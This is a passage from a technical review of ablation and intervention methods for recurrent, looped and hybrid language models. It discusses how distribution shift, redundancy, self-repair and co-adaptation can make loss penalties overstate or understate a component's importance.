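Another test on the same model separates missing information from misleading values more cleanly. At every pass, the block receives the current state and an anchor, which is the fixed output of the opening layer. Hegazy and colleagues found that replacing the anchor with zeros raised the loss by 5.40 nats, while replacing it with a second copy of the current state raised it by only 0.70. The copy adds no information, so the block has the same information in both runs. The difference of 4.70 nats, or 87% of the penalty from using zeros, must come from how the network reacts to zeros.

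### Harm without any missing information

Some networks fail when they run for longer than they did in training. Nothing has been removed from these networks, so these failures show the effect of unfamiliar states on its own.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. The models' perplexity can rise steeply beyond that length. In the 130-million-parameter model, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. Their "unexplored states hypothesis" is that long texts produce kinds of states the model never trained on.

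In the test, three models were trained for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with starting states other than the usual zeros. The table shows whether the models could then handle texts of 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state in the extra training | 370M model | 780M model | 1.3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of a fixed size | Slightly better | No | No |
| Noise with the mean and spread of real final states | Much better | Much better | No |
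| The real final state of another text | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The extra training texts were no longer than before, so the models evidently needed practice with realistic states, not longer texts. In the largest model, matching the mean and spread was not enough to make a state realistic (middle row), probably because the numbers in a state depend on one another. A rescaled frozen state keeps more of those relations than independent noise does, but calibrating its mean and spread doesn't guarantee that it is realistic.

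*Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) lists several other explanations for these failures, including a state so large for the training length that the model never learns to forget, and concludes that the causes remain unclear. The problem also varies with training and design. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), a small Mamba-2 trained with weight decay started to get worse almost immediately past its training length, while versions fine-tuned with dropout handled longer texts. According to *Mamba-3* (2026), a Mamba-3 model with 1.5 billion parameters still does well at lengths where Mamba-2 gets worse.

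The baseline run in a freezing experiment should therefore stay within the training length. If the normally updated state is already making predictions worse, the baseline loss is too high and the measured penalty is too low. Freezing at token 2,000 might even improve later predictions by keeping the state in the range it had in training.

A large change in the predictions doesn't prove that the memory is useful, either. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared predictions at token 8,192 with and without the early part of the text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, leaving out the first tokens greatly changed the predictions, although such distant tokens should rarely matter. They conclude that the model had become too dependent on states from the beginning of a text.

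Looped models can fail in the same way when they make extra passes. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained several small looped networks on puzzles and arithmetic, using 16 passes. One design solved 95% of a set of additions after 32 passes but only 5% after 128. The gated recurrent transformer is much less sensitive. Its loss rises only from 2.68 to 2.74 when it makes 12 passes instead of six.

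### Which unfamiliar values do harm?

An unfamiliar value in a recurrent state can affect the module's output only if later queries read the unfamiliar part. If an intervention changes the state by δS, and δSᵀq = 0 for every later query q, the output does not change, however large δS is.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions push internal values outside their natural distribution. It separates harmless departures from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that the network does not use in normal runs. It proposes training interventions to stay close to natural values along the directions that affect the result. So far this works only in simple settings, and there is no general way to tell which departures are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that a general test is hard to develop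 because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known cases to check the test against.

An experimenter learns more by measuring the harm an abnormal state does, for example with a fitted constant, than by measuring how far the state is from normal values. In the gated recurrent transformer, the states before and after the first pass score 0.996 out of 1 on a common similarity measure, yet the loss differs by 1.52 nats. The Mamba-2 model trained with states from other texts had larger states than the original at almost every position, but it predicted long texts better. Li and Janson add that almost any intervention on a network is abnormal in a strict sense, because the values of its neurons nearly determine one another.

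Another option is to make the intervention familiar through training. If a network trains with dropout, which sets random components to zero, a zero becomes a normal sign that a component is missing. Li and Janson warn that such training also encourages the network to spread each computation over many components, which makes each one look less important. Training with states from other texts would likewise make a state swap less disruptive, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that it also made the models less dependent on distant text.

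### The Depth Control Protocol

In September 2026, Dau and colleagues published controls for stopping a looped model early. They tested these controls mainly on Sona, a model with 542.8 million parameters that they trained on mathematical text. Sona has 16 ordinary layers followed by two blocks, A and B. It normally applies block A four times and then block B four times, so a normal run always has eight block applications.

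Stopping after the first application raises the loss by 1.4251 nats. Dau and colleagues argue that stopping early changes three things: how many times a block adds to the residual stream, how many different iterations the model runs, and whether the output layer receives the kind of values it trained on. Their main control keeps the number of applications at eight by repeating one of them. In the table, A1 is the first iteration of block A, and so on.

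| Applications | Loss | Change from the row above | Their label for the change | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 only | 2.643 | – | – | – |
| A1 eight times | 1.960 | −0.683 | Number of applications | 47.9% |
| A1, A2, A3, then A4 five times | 1.999 | +0.039 | Distinct iterations | −2.8% |
| A1 to A4, then B1 to B4 | 1.217 | −0.781 | Combining the two blocks | 54.8% |

The shares add up to the whole gap, apart from rounding, because each comparison starts where the previous one ended. Dau and colleagues infer that recurrent depth itself contributes almost nothing to this model, and that measuring the benefit of depth by stopping the recurrence early overstates it by about a factor of two.

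The arithmetic is right, but the labels don't support that inference. All four iterations of block A use the same weights and differ only in the state they receive and in a learned embedding that marks the iteration number. When the model runs A1 eight times, each application starts from the previous result, so the state changes eight times. This is the recurrence h_(r+1) = F(h_r) that defines a looped model. The control removes the changing markers but keeps the recurrent depth.

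In a model without such markers, the second and third rows of the table would describe the same computation, so the share for distinct iterations would be exactly zero, however much the loop contributed. Dau and colleagues say they can't separate repeating the block from running more iterations in Huginn, because it has only one block and the two are the same thing. The same is true inside Sona's block A, apart from the markers.

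The 47.9% is therefore the benefit of sending the state through block A seven more times, which most people would call a benefit of recurrent depth. Some of it may come from the extra passes bringing the state closer to the states the output layer was trained on, but the control does not measure how much. The −2.8% shows that the iteration markers in block A hardly matter.

The last share, 54.8%, also combines two effects. During training, the output layer always received the result of block B, but in the first three rows it receives the result of block A. The share therefore includes both block B's contribution and the loss added by giving the output layer unfamiliar values.

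A further control gives direct evidence that untrained conditions raise the loss. Dau and colleagues skipped the early applications and ran only the last ones. The loss was 1.938 with B3 and B4 alone, compared with 2.358 with all four iterations of block B. The longer run does more computation on the same text, so a lack of computation can't explain why it is 0.42 nats worse. A likely reason is that B1 normally receives the output of block A and can't handle a state that hasn't passed through block A.

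### Refitting the temperature

Dau and colleagues estimated part of the output layer's problem with a single number, the temperature T. The model computes a score z_i for each token, and the probabilities become

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the predictions less confident, and one below 1 makes them more confident. Neither changes how the tokens are ranked, so refitting the temperature can correct the model's confidence but not its top choice.

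Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 95% and another 5%. At a temperature of 1.45, these become 88% and 12%. The loss rises by 0.07 nats if the first token is right and falls by 0.84 if the second is. The correction therefore lowers the average loss when the second token is right more than about 8% of the time.

The researchers fitted a temperature for each stopping point on separate text. The best temperature was between 1.43 and 1.48 after one, two or four applications, and 0.91 after all eight, so the stopped model was far too confident. Using these temperatures reduced the loss after one application from 2.643 to 2.257 nats, but reduced the full model's loss only from 1.217 to 1.197. The gap between them fell from 1.425 to 1.060 nats, so miscalibration accounts for 25.6% of the original gap. This share overlaps with the others and can't be added to them. It is also a lower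 bound on the share due to the output layer, because a single temperature can't correct all of that layer's errors.

### Training on the shorter runs

If the miscalibration arises because the output layer was trained only with eight applications, training with fewer should remove it. Dau and colleagues took a checkpoint of Sona where the calibration share was 29.9% and trained copies for 1,000 more steps. One copy always ran eight applications, and its share barely fell, to 27.3%. Another stopped after a random number of applications from one to eight, and its share fell to 5.1%.

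A third copy trained with varying numbers of iterations within each block but always ran both blocks. Its share was 34.0%, no better than before. Varied training helps only if it includes the condition being tested, and this copy had never trained on runs that stopped inside block A, as the test requires.

The same training with random stopping points also gives a higher estimate of the total effect of unfamiliar conditions. It reduced the loss after one application from 2.84 to about 1.70. Relative to the original full model, the penalty for stopping fell from 1.40 to 0.26 nats, a reduction of 81%. Not all of this reduction came from removing distribution shift, since training can also make block A do more in its first application. For this checkpoint, unfamiliar conditions therefore account for at least 30% of the penalty, and possibly as much as about 80%. The training also raised the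 loss with all eight applications from 1.44 to 1.58.

Dau and colleagues then trained three more models that differed only in the number of applications used in training, and wrote down their predictions beforehand.

| Applications in training | Penalty for stopping after one | Calibration share |
|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | 1.30 nats | 23.5% |
| 1 to 8 | 0.06 nats | −3.7% |
| 5 to 8 | 1.23 nats | 11.8% |

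The third model had trained with varied depth, but a single application was outside its training range, so it still had a large penalty and a miscalibrated output there. Two other networks came to depend more on fixed training conditions the longer they trained under them. In the first model, the calibration share grew from −0.9% after 1,500 training steps to 23.5% after 6,000. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu saw something similar in a small Mamba-2, which failed on long texts only after extended training.

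Unfamiliar conditions don't explain every large penalty in looped models. Huginn was trained with a varying number of passes, 32 on average. Stopping it after one pass raises the loss by 1.84 nats, compared with 0.002 nats after 16 passes. Refitting the temperature removes none of the 1.84-nat increase.

Training on varied depths also does not protect a model from other interventions. Dau and colleagues added random noise to the state, scaled to 10% of the state's length. The noise shrank by about 11% per pass in Huginn but grew by about 7% per pass in Sona, and training Sona with random stopping points reduced that growth only to 5%. An abnormal state inserted early in Sona's loop could therefore do more damage than the same state inserted late, even after the output layer has learned to decode states from every depth.

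## Can a small penalty hide a component that matters?

Unfamiliar conditions usually make a loss penalty too high. Other effects can make it too low, even close to zero for a component the model relies on. Another component may do the same job, later layers may compensate, a later pass may rebuild what the intervention deleted, or averaging over tokens may hide a large effect on a few of them.

### Two states with the same information

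In the earlier example with documents about rivers and markets, the loss was 0.500 nats when the topic was available to the model and 0.693 when it was not. Now suppose that two recurrent states, A and B, both carry information about the topic, and that the experimenter can set either one to a neutral value. The table shows the losses for three ways the model might use them.

| Condition | Either state suffices | Each supplies half the evidence | Both are needed |
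|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A off | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.693 |
| B off | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.693 |
| Both off | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Sum of single penalties | 0 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Joint penalty | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

If either state is enough on its own, the loss penalty for freezing just one is zero, so an experimenter who tests the states one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

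In the middle column, each state doubles the odds of the topic's word whether or not the other is present, so neither is a backup for the other. Together they give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. Without A the odds are 2 to 1, and the loss is −0.8 ln(2/3) − 0.2 ln(1/3) = 0.544. The loss is nearly flat around the best prediction, so removing one state raises it only a little, and removing the second raises it more. As a result, the single penalties add up to less than half of the joint penalty. Adding up the penalties of single layers can therefore understate what a recurrent system contributes, even if nothing in the network compensates.

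The sum can also be too large, as in the last column, where the model needs both states and removing either one does as much damage as removing both. *Wired for Overconfidence*, a 2026 study of components that make language models express too much confidence, reports that removing the top ten components together had much less effect than the sum of the ten single removals.

Running all four conditions shows whether a component is a backup or is unused. In the converted Mistral-7B, switching off the linear attention made almost no difference on the benchmarks tested, even when the attention window was already off, so the linear attention was not a backup on those benchmarks.

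### Where the "but for" test fails

Lawyers have long known this problem from the "but for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of a firing squad in which Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the same moment as Cynthia's passes through his brain. Either shot alone would have killed him, so he would still have died if one of them had not fired. Under the test, then, neither shot caused his death. An effect with more than one sufficient cause is called overdetermined.

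An ablation is a "but for" test of a network component. It resembles the counterfactual theory of causation, whose best-known version is David Lewis's from 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many philosophers, though not Lewis, take overdetermination to show that an effect need not depend counterfactually on each of its causes.

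The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed an alternative in 1985. As *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains, he defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. Alice's shot qualifies because it is necessary to a sufficient set of conditions that leaves out Cynthia's shot. For a network, this means testing A with B already switched off. In the first column of the table, doing so raises A's penalty from 0 to 0.193 nats.

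*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies these ideas to neural networks. It distinguishes overdetermination, in which both causes act at once, from preemption, in which one cause keeps the other from acting. For example, if Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's arrives, Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel causes in these models usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect.

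Whether an experimenter sees that effect depends on the measure. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads promoted the answer from general knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 heads changed the model's answer, removing just one never did. Single removals still reduced the lead of the general-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points. A count of changed answers would miss most of these heads, while a continuous measure such as the loss could detect them. The redundancy was much weaker in PaliGemma 3B, where the share was 35.3%.

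If a network spreads information over many units, disabling one of them may barely change the loss. In a small language model studied in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), disabling a unit that distinguished function words from content words changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the direction that represents this distinction from the layer's whole output, and so from every unit at once, raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. The ratio doesn't show how large the increase was in nats.

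*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which components are unimportant on a given input only if any combination of them can be removed without changing the output. Removing them all together can miss components that cancel each other. If one adds 1 to a token's score and another subtracts 1, the score changes when either is removed alone but not when both are. With 24 layers there are about 16.8 million combinations, so in practice an experimenter would have to test a sample.

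### Later layers that compensate

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small. When they disabled the attention heads that copied a name to the output, other heads, which became known as backup heads, began to copy it instead.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared how far this lowered the logit of the model's preferred next token (its score before conversion to a probability) with the layer's direct contribution to that logit.

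For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since the damage could also disrupt later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the damage, and later feed-forward layers that normally lowered the preferred token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, so the earlier explanation that dropout teaches networks to cope with missing parts does not apply here.

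In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If the head contributed D to the correct token's logit z, and its replacement contributes nothing, the change from this source is

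Δz = (S/S′ − 1) z − (S/S′) D

Suppose z is 15, D is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

They also traced some of the effect to neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This small drop accurately measures the head's net contribution. A gap between direct contribution and penalty therefore doesn't prove that a backup exists.

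### Finding the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) presents a way to find backup components that are inactive in the undamaged model. Its main tests measure how strongly GPT-2 small favors one name over the other when completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to".

Three heads contribute 2.52 directly to a margin of 2.57, yet removing all three lowers the margin by only 0.28. After the removal, the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the known backups account for only about half of the compensation by attention heads. Removing the eleven main and backup heads individually lowers the margin by a total of 0.67, but removing them together lowers it by 1.30.

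A short proof shows why single removals can't identify a perfect backup. Let q be 1 when the main heads work and 0 when they are gone, and let a be the backup's output. Suppose their combined contribution to the answer is

q + (1 − q) a

With q = 1, the contribution equals 1 whatever the value of a. Removing the backup or slightly changing its output therefore has no effect, just as for a head unrelated to the task. With q = 0, the contribution equals a, so the answer depends entirely on the backup. The experimenter has to damage the main heads to tell the backup from an unrelated head.

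The method therefore measures the effect of removing each candidate head, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the researchers ranked heads by single removals from the intact model. When they replaced the main heads with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the main heads. Keeping the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model raised the original 94% to 98%, which rules out rescaling as the explanation.

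A growing penalty doesn't by itself prove that a component responds to damage. In the middle column of the two-state example, B's penalty rises from 0.044 to 0.149 nats when A is off, although B does the same thing in both cases. The researchers therefore also held selected heads at their undamaged outputs after removing the main heads, and measured how much further the margin fell. They call this freezing, but the fixed values come from a separate, undamaged run rather than an earlier step of the same run.

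| Eight heads held at their undamaged outputs | Further fall in margin | Known backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Largest growth in effect | 0.90 | 4 |
| Largest effect with the main heads removed | 0.03 | 1 |
| Random heads | 0.27 (± 0.37) | 0.25 on average |
| Heads most active on the same inputs as the main heads | 1.97 | 3 |
| Heads with the highest gradient-based importance in the intact model | 1.36 | 0 |

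Two other sets of heads gave larger falls than the set chosen by growth. The researchers don't treat the size of the fall as a share of the repair. Holding a head fixed blocks all of its responses to the damage, whether or not they replace the missing function, and later heads also react to that change. The falls for different sets can overlap, so they need not add up to the total repair.

To check whether a selection of heads matched the known backups, the researchers removed the main heads along with either the selection or the known backups, then compared the resulting margins. The average difference was 0.99 for heads chosen by growth, 1.24 for random heads, 1.79 for heads active on the same inputs, and 2.70 for heads chosen by the gradient-based method. Choosing by growth was therefore modestly better than chance. Across four kinds of main heads, including the name-copying ones, the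 rank correlation between growth and measured repair averaged only 0.12. The growth method also requires knowing the main heads in advance.

The same two tests could be applied to a hybrid model with a frozen recurrent state. The experimenter would first look for attention layers whose penalties grow after the freeze, then hold those layers at the outputs they produce without the freeze. Qwen3.5-9B would be worth testing because Zeng and colleagues found that its later attention layers compensated for a silenced recurrent block.

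### Content that later passes rebuild

In a looped model, the component that repairs the damage can be the same block of layers on its next pass. Wang and Reid tested this in September 2026 on Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times. They identified a direction in the model's internal vectors for each of many words, based on how changes along it affect later states. To delete a concept, they removed the part of the vector h that lies along its direction d, which has length one:

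h ← h − (h · d) d

In one experiment, researchers took 42 questions that Ouro normally answered correctly and deleted a concept on which each answer depended. Deleting the concept in loops 2, 3 and 4 reduced accuracy to 71%, but deleting it only in loop 2 left all 42 answers correct because the later loops derived it again from the context.

When the researchers made a wider deletion in loop 2, removing the ten directions that best reconstructed each internal vector, only six of the 42 answers stayed correct. The later loops could restore one missing concept but not most of the content that these directions carry. Removing ten directions for random words left 87% to 97% of answers correct across the three models in the study. However, this control probably removed less of each vector, because the ten directions in the wider deletion were chosen for how much of the vector they explain. Some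 of the damage may therefore come from the size of the change.

A related experiment tracked this recovery across loops. The researchers replaced one concept with another in loop 2, which should have changed the answer. In the trials where the final answer didn't change, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of loop 2 but fell to 44th by the end of loop 4, when the original answer ranked first again. Repeating the replacement in all remaining loops raised the success rate from 21% to 38%.

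Huginn rebuilds its state from the encoded prompt, which it receives again at every pass. Wang and Reid replaced this input partway through with the encoding of a similar prompt. The final answer switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at pass 12 of 16. The old content lasted only about two passes once the original input was gone.

Resetting such a state once, early in the loop, may therefore barely raise the loss, even if the model can't work without the state. The penalty then measures how well the remaining passes recover. To find out what the state contributes, the experimenter has to reset it at every remaining pass or keep it frozen to the end. In StateLoop, for example, replacing the second state once barely raised the loss, while freezing it raised the loss a lot.

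A token-recurrent state also refills after a single reset. In a hybrid model, some of what later tokens write to it may come from attention to text before the reset. Resetting the state at every token prevents this recovery within the module, but other modules may still hold copies of the information, so the experimenter may also need to reset several modules at once.

### Large effects on rare tokens

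Suppose a model's predictions depend on its state for only one token in a thousand, and that freezing the state adds 5 nats to the loss on each of those tokens. The probability of such a token could fall from 50% to 0.3%, but the mean loss would rise by only 0.005 nats and perplexity by 0.5%. The names that the Block-Recurrent Transformer recovered from much earlier in a book are examples of tokens that depend on the state.

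A short test may miss them. A test of 2,000 tokens would contain two on average and, if they occur independently, has a 14% chance of containing none. Small improvements elsewhere can also cancel them out. If the other 999 tokens in every thousand each improve by 0.005 nats, the mean penalty is almost exactly zero. A larger test set reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove this cancellation, so the experimenter also has to look at individual tokens.

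For each attention head, Rushing and Nanda dealt with the problem by selecting the 2% of tokens to which the head made the largest direct contribution. An experimenter could instead find which kinds of token have the largest penalties, then measure the penalty for those kinds on new text.

A better test uses text for which the model should need the component. If the state is frozen at t0, such text introduces a fact after t0 and requires it later. If the model also has a short attention window, the fact must have left that window by the time it is needed. Text that introduces the same fact before t0 is a control, since the frozen state could already contain it.

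The test data should also vary. Mueller describes one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms. Both help a model predict country names. On a narrow set of questions, the two may always be active together, so removing either one changes little. Questions that contain only one kind of term would show that the components have different functions.

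## Does a large penalty show that a component is necessary?

A component can be necessary in three senses, and a large loss penalty is evidence for only one of them.

| Necessary for | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| These weights | Does the trained model, as it stands, need the component? | Disable it while the model runs |
| This architecture | Would the same design do worse if it trained without the component? | Train a new model without it |
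| The task | Does every design that does the job need such a component? | Look for a design that manages without it |

Ablating a component at inference shows how much the trained weights rely on it, but not whether the architecture needs it. Freezing StateLoop's second state raised the loss by 0.71 nats, yet when Song and colleagues trained a new model with the state reset at every pass, its loss was only 0.02 nats higher than the full model's. StateLoop's trained weights rely heavily on carrying the state from pass to pass, while the architecture gains little from it.

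A component can be necessary in one architecture without being necessary for the task. In a model without attention, the recurrent state is the main route by which earlier text reaches a prediction, so the model needs it for anything that depends on a long context. A Transformer can do the same task without a recurrent state because it can use the earlier text through attention.

### How weights come to depend on a part they could do without

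In the earlier example with documents about rivers and markets, the best possible loss is 0.500 nats, which the model reaches by giving the topic's word odds of 4 to 1. Suppose two states, A and B, both carry the topic, and the model multiplies the odds it gets from each. Only the product affects the loss, so the three models in the table make identical predictions when intact.

| Odds from A | Odds from B | Penalty for removing A | Penalty for removing B | Penalty for removing A and retraining |
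|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 0 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 16 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 0.832 | 0.115 | 0 |

In the last row, A's odds are too high and B's odds bring them back down. Without A, only B's correction remains, and the model favors the wrong word. But a model trained without A learns to get odds of 4 to 1 from B, and its loss is no higher.

Training does not correct such an uneven split. If a and b are the logarithms of the two odds, the loss depends only on a + b, so its gradient is the same for both. Plain gradient descent therefore changes a and b by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them never changes. As a result, two training runs can reach the same loss but give very different penalties. This mutual adjustment of parts that train together is called co-adaptation.

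The penalty can even have the wrong sign as a measure of a component's value, as happened with a recurrent network in *Recoding latent sentence representations* (Ulmer, 2019). Ulmer added a "recoder" to an LSTM, a recurrent design that predates the Transformer. At every token, the recoder adjusted the network's internal state in the direction that reduced an error signal. In one version, the signal was the network's estimated uncertainty, and the network learned the size of the adjustments.

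| Condition | Perplexity on test text |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the recoder | 140.50 |
| Trained with the recoder, tested without it | 145.74 |
| Trained and tested without the recoder | 126.60 |
| Trained without the recoder, tested with it | 127.04 |

The network that never had a recoder had a loss 0.10 nats lower than the one that kept it, even though removing the recoder from the latter raised its loss by 0.04 nats. Ulmer concludes that training with this kind of recoder led to worse weights. The 5.24-point rise in perplexity from removing the recoder is uncertain, because results varied by about nine points across the four runs, but the gap to the ordinary network is much larger.

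When Ulmer fixed the size of the adjustments instead, removing the recoder barely changed the network's perplexity, which was still 138.01, well above 126.60. So a component can have a lasting effect on the other weights during training but no measurable effect by the end.

### Training a model without the component

*An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA--SSM Hybrid Language Model* compares five small models trained from scratch for the same number of steps. Each layer of the full hybrid has an attention path and a recurrent path side by side. Its feed-forward network has eight "experts" and uses two of them for each token. The study also includes a hybrid and a Transformer, both with ordinary feed-forward networks.

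| Model | Parameters used per token | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hybrid | 217 million | 240 | 5.480 |
| Without attention | 203 million | 239 | 5.476 |
| Without the recurrent path | 177 million | 315 | 5.753 |
| Hybrid, ordinary feed-forward network | 171 million | 231 | 5.443 |
| Transformer, ordinary feed-forward network | 117 million | 263 | 5.572 |

Leaving out the recurrent path raises the loss by 0.273 nats, while leaving out attention makes little difference. At first glance, this suggests that the architecture needs recurrence but not attention.

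The last two rows weaken that interpretation. The Transformer also has no recurrent path, yet it beats the hybrid without recurrence by 0.18 nats with fewer parameters. It uses standard attention, whereas the hybrids use a compressed form that saves memory. The Transformer is only 0.129 nats worse than the hybrid with the same type of feed-forward network. About half of the 0.273 nats may therefore come from how poorly the remaining parts of this hybrid design work alone.

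All these numbers are rough because of the single runs, the unequal sizes, and the possible overlap between the test and training text. The comparison also came after only 4,000 training steps, when every model was still poor, so it partly measures how fast each model learns.

In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with models of about one billion parameters. After each model trained on 60 billion tokens, the loss on web text was 2.750 nats with attention alone, 2.758 with Mamba-2 alone, 2.735 for a hybrid that alternates the two kinds of layer, and 2.728 for a hybrid that combines them within some layers. The next table shows versions that used equal amounts of computation instead, with their scores after further training on three tasks.

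| Model | Loss on web text | Summarizing long government reports | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2.750 | 20.6 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| Mamba-2 only | 2.736 | 13.1 | 36.5 | 55.6 |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.716 | 19.6 | 51.7 | 54.9 |
| Hybrid, combined within layers | 2.709 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 55.4 |

Models with only attention or only recurrence come within 0.05 nats of the best hybrid at predicting ordinary text, so neither component is necessary for that task. Yet zeroing the Mamba-2 paths of the trained Falcon-H1-0.5B raised its loss by 3.96 nats, about a hundred times the gap between Bae and colleagues' better hybrid and their attention-only model. The two experiments used different models, and the attention-only model has extra attention layers where the hybrid has recurrent ones. Still, such a large difference suggests that most of Falcon-H1's penalty arises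 because its remaining weights were trained to work with the Mamba-2 paths, not because a language model needs recurrence.

The answer depends on the task. The model without attention has a lower loss than the one without recurrence, but it scores far lower on long reports and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, the model without attention does slightly better than the others.

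In another test, the models had to find a number hidden in a text. The attention-only model failed almost completely beyond the 8,000 tokens it had trained on, but both hybrids still worked at up to about 1.5 times that length. Bae and colleagues attribute the Transformer's trouble with longer texts to the way it encodes positions, so a different encoding might remove the need for recurrence there too.

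### When a retrained ablation misses its target

Retraining a model without a component avoids testing weights that had adapted to it, but removing the component can change other things as well. *Memoir* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) studies a tiny model with a fast memory, which the model can rewrite as it processes each input. The model runs several passes over its internal state before answering. To test whether it should write to the memory during those passes, Jaber and Jaber trained one version that did and one that wrote only afterwards. In each pair of runs, the two versions started from identical weights and received the same data.

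The task was to recall the value stored under a key, with similar keys as distractors. After 240 training steps, the version that wrote during its passes recalled 52% of values, and the other version recalled 66%. The difference was 13.5 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 22.8), and the other version scored higher in 10 of 12 pairs.

The harm in the version that writes during the passes could come from the number of writes rather than their timing. That version made about seven times as many writes, and the task was designed so that writes under similar keys interfere with one another. Jaber and Jaber acknowledge this and propose a third version, which would collect the writes from all passes and apply them once at the end, with the same total strength.

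The result also depended on the training budget. After 960 steps, both versions recalled every value, so the early gap reflected how fast they learned, at least on this task. Because both scores were perfect, they can't rule out a lasting gap on a harder task.

In another experiment, removing recurrence lowered accuracy by more than the whole recurrent module could have added. *MetaState* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which begin with a fully masked text and fill in the words over many steps. Normally, each step receives only the words chosen so far. MetaState adds a memory of 64 vectors that passes from one step to the next. The researchers trained only this add-on and left the weights of the original model, or backbone, unchanged. To remove the recurrence, they set the memory to zero before every step. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths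 problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| Condition | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, HumanEval | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 74.8% | 56.1% | 78.5% | 37.2% |
| With MetaState | 78.1% | 59.8% | 79.5% | 39.6% |
| With MetaState, memory set to zero at every step | 77.6% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 23.8% |

Removing the recurrence lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score by 16.9 points, although the entire add-on had raised it by only 1.0. LLaDA scores 78.5% without the add-on, so it doesn't need the memory to solve these problems. Most of the drop comes from how the rest of the add-on changes the backbone's input when the memory is empty.

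Xia and colleagues say that all their ablations used the same training setup, but not whether this variant trained with an empty memory or only had one at inference. If it trained with an empty memory, the result is odd. The add-on has almost no effect on the backbone at the start of training, so a variant that learned nothing would have scored close to 78.5%. In that case, training must have made the variant worse at solving problems, which is possible because the training objective was to predict masked words.

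On Dream, removing the recurrence eliminated only 0.5 of the 3.3 points gained on GSM8K, so most of the benefit came from other parts of the add-on. The apparent improvement on HumanEval amounts to only two of its 164 problems.

Xia and colleagues suggest that Dream stays more coherent from step to step and so depends less on memory. Their measurements don't support this directly, because the internal states of consecutive steps were about equally similar in both backbones (0.975 and 0.977 out of 1). The memory vectors were much larger in LLaDA, which is consistent with a stronger effect on that model.

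The result for Dream may also depend on the setting. The models fill in text block by block, and these tests used blocks of 32 tokens. With blocks of 128 tokens, the add-on raised Dream's GSM8K accuracy from 52.0% to 74.8%. Removing the recurrence might lower accuracy much more at that block size.

### Do ablations predict which parts can be replaced?

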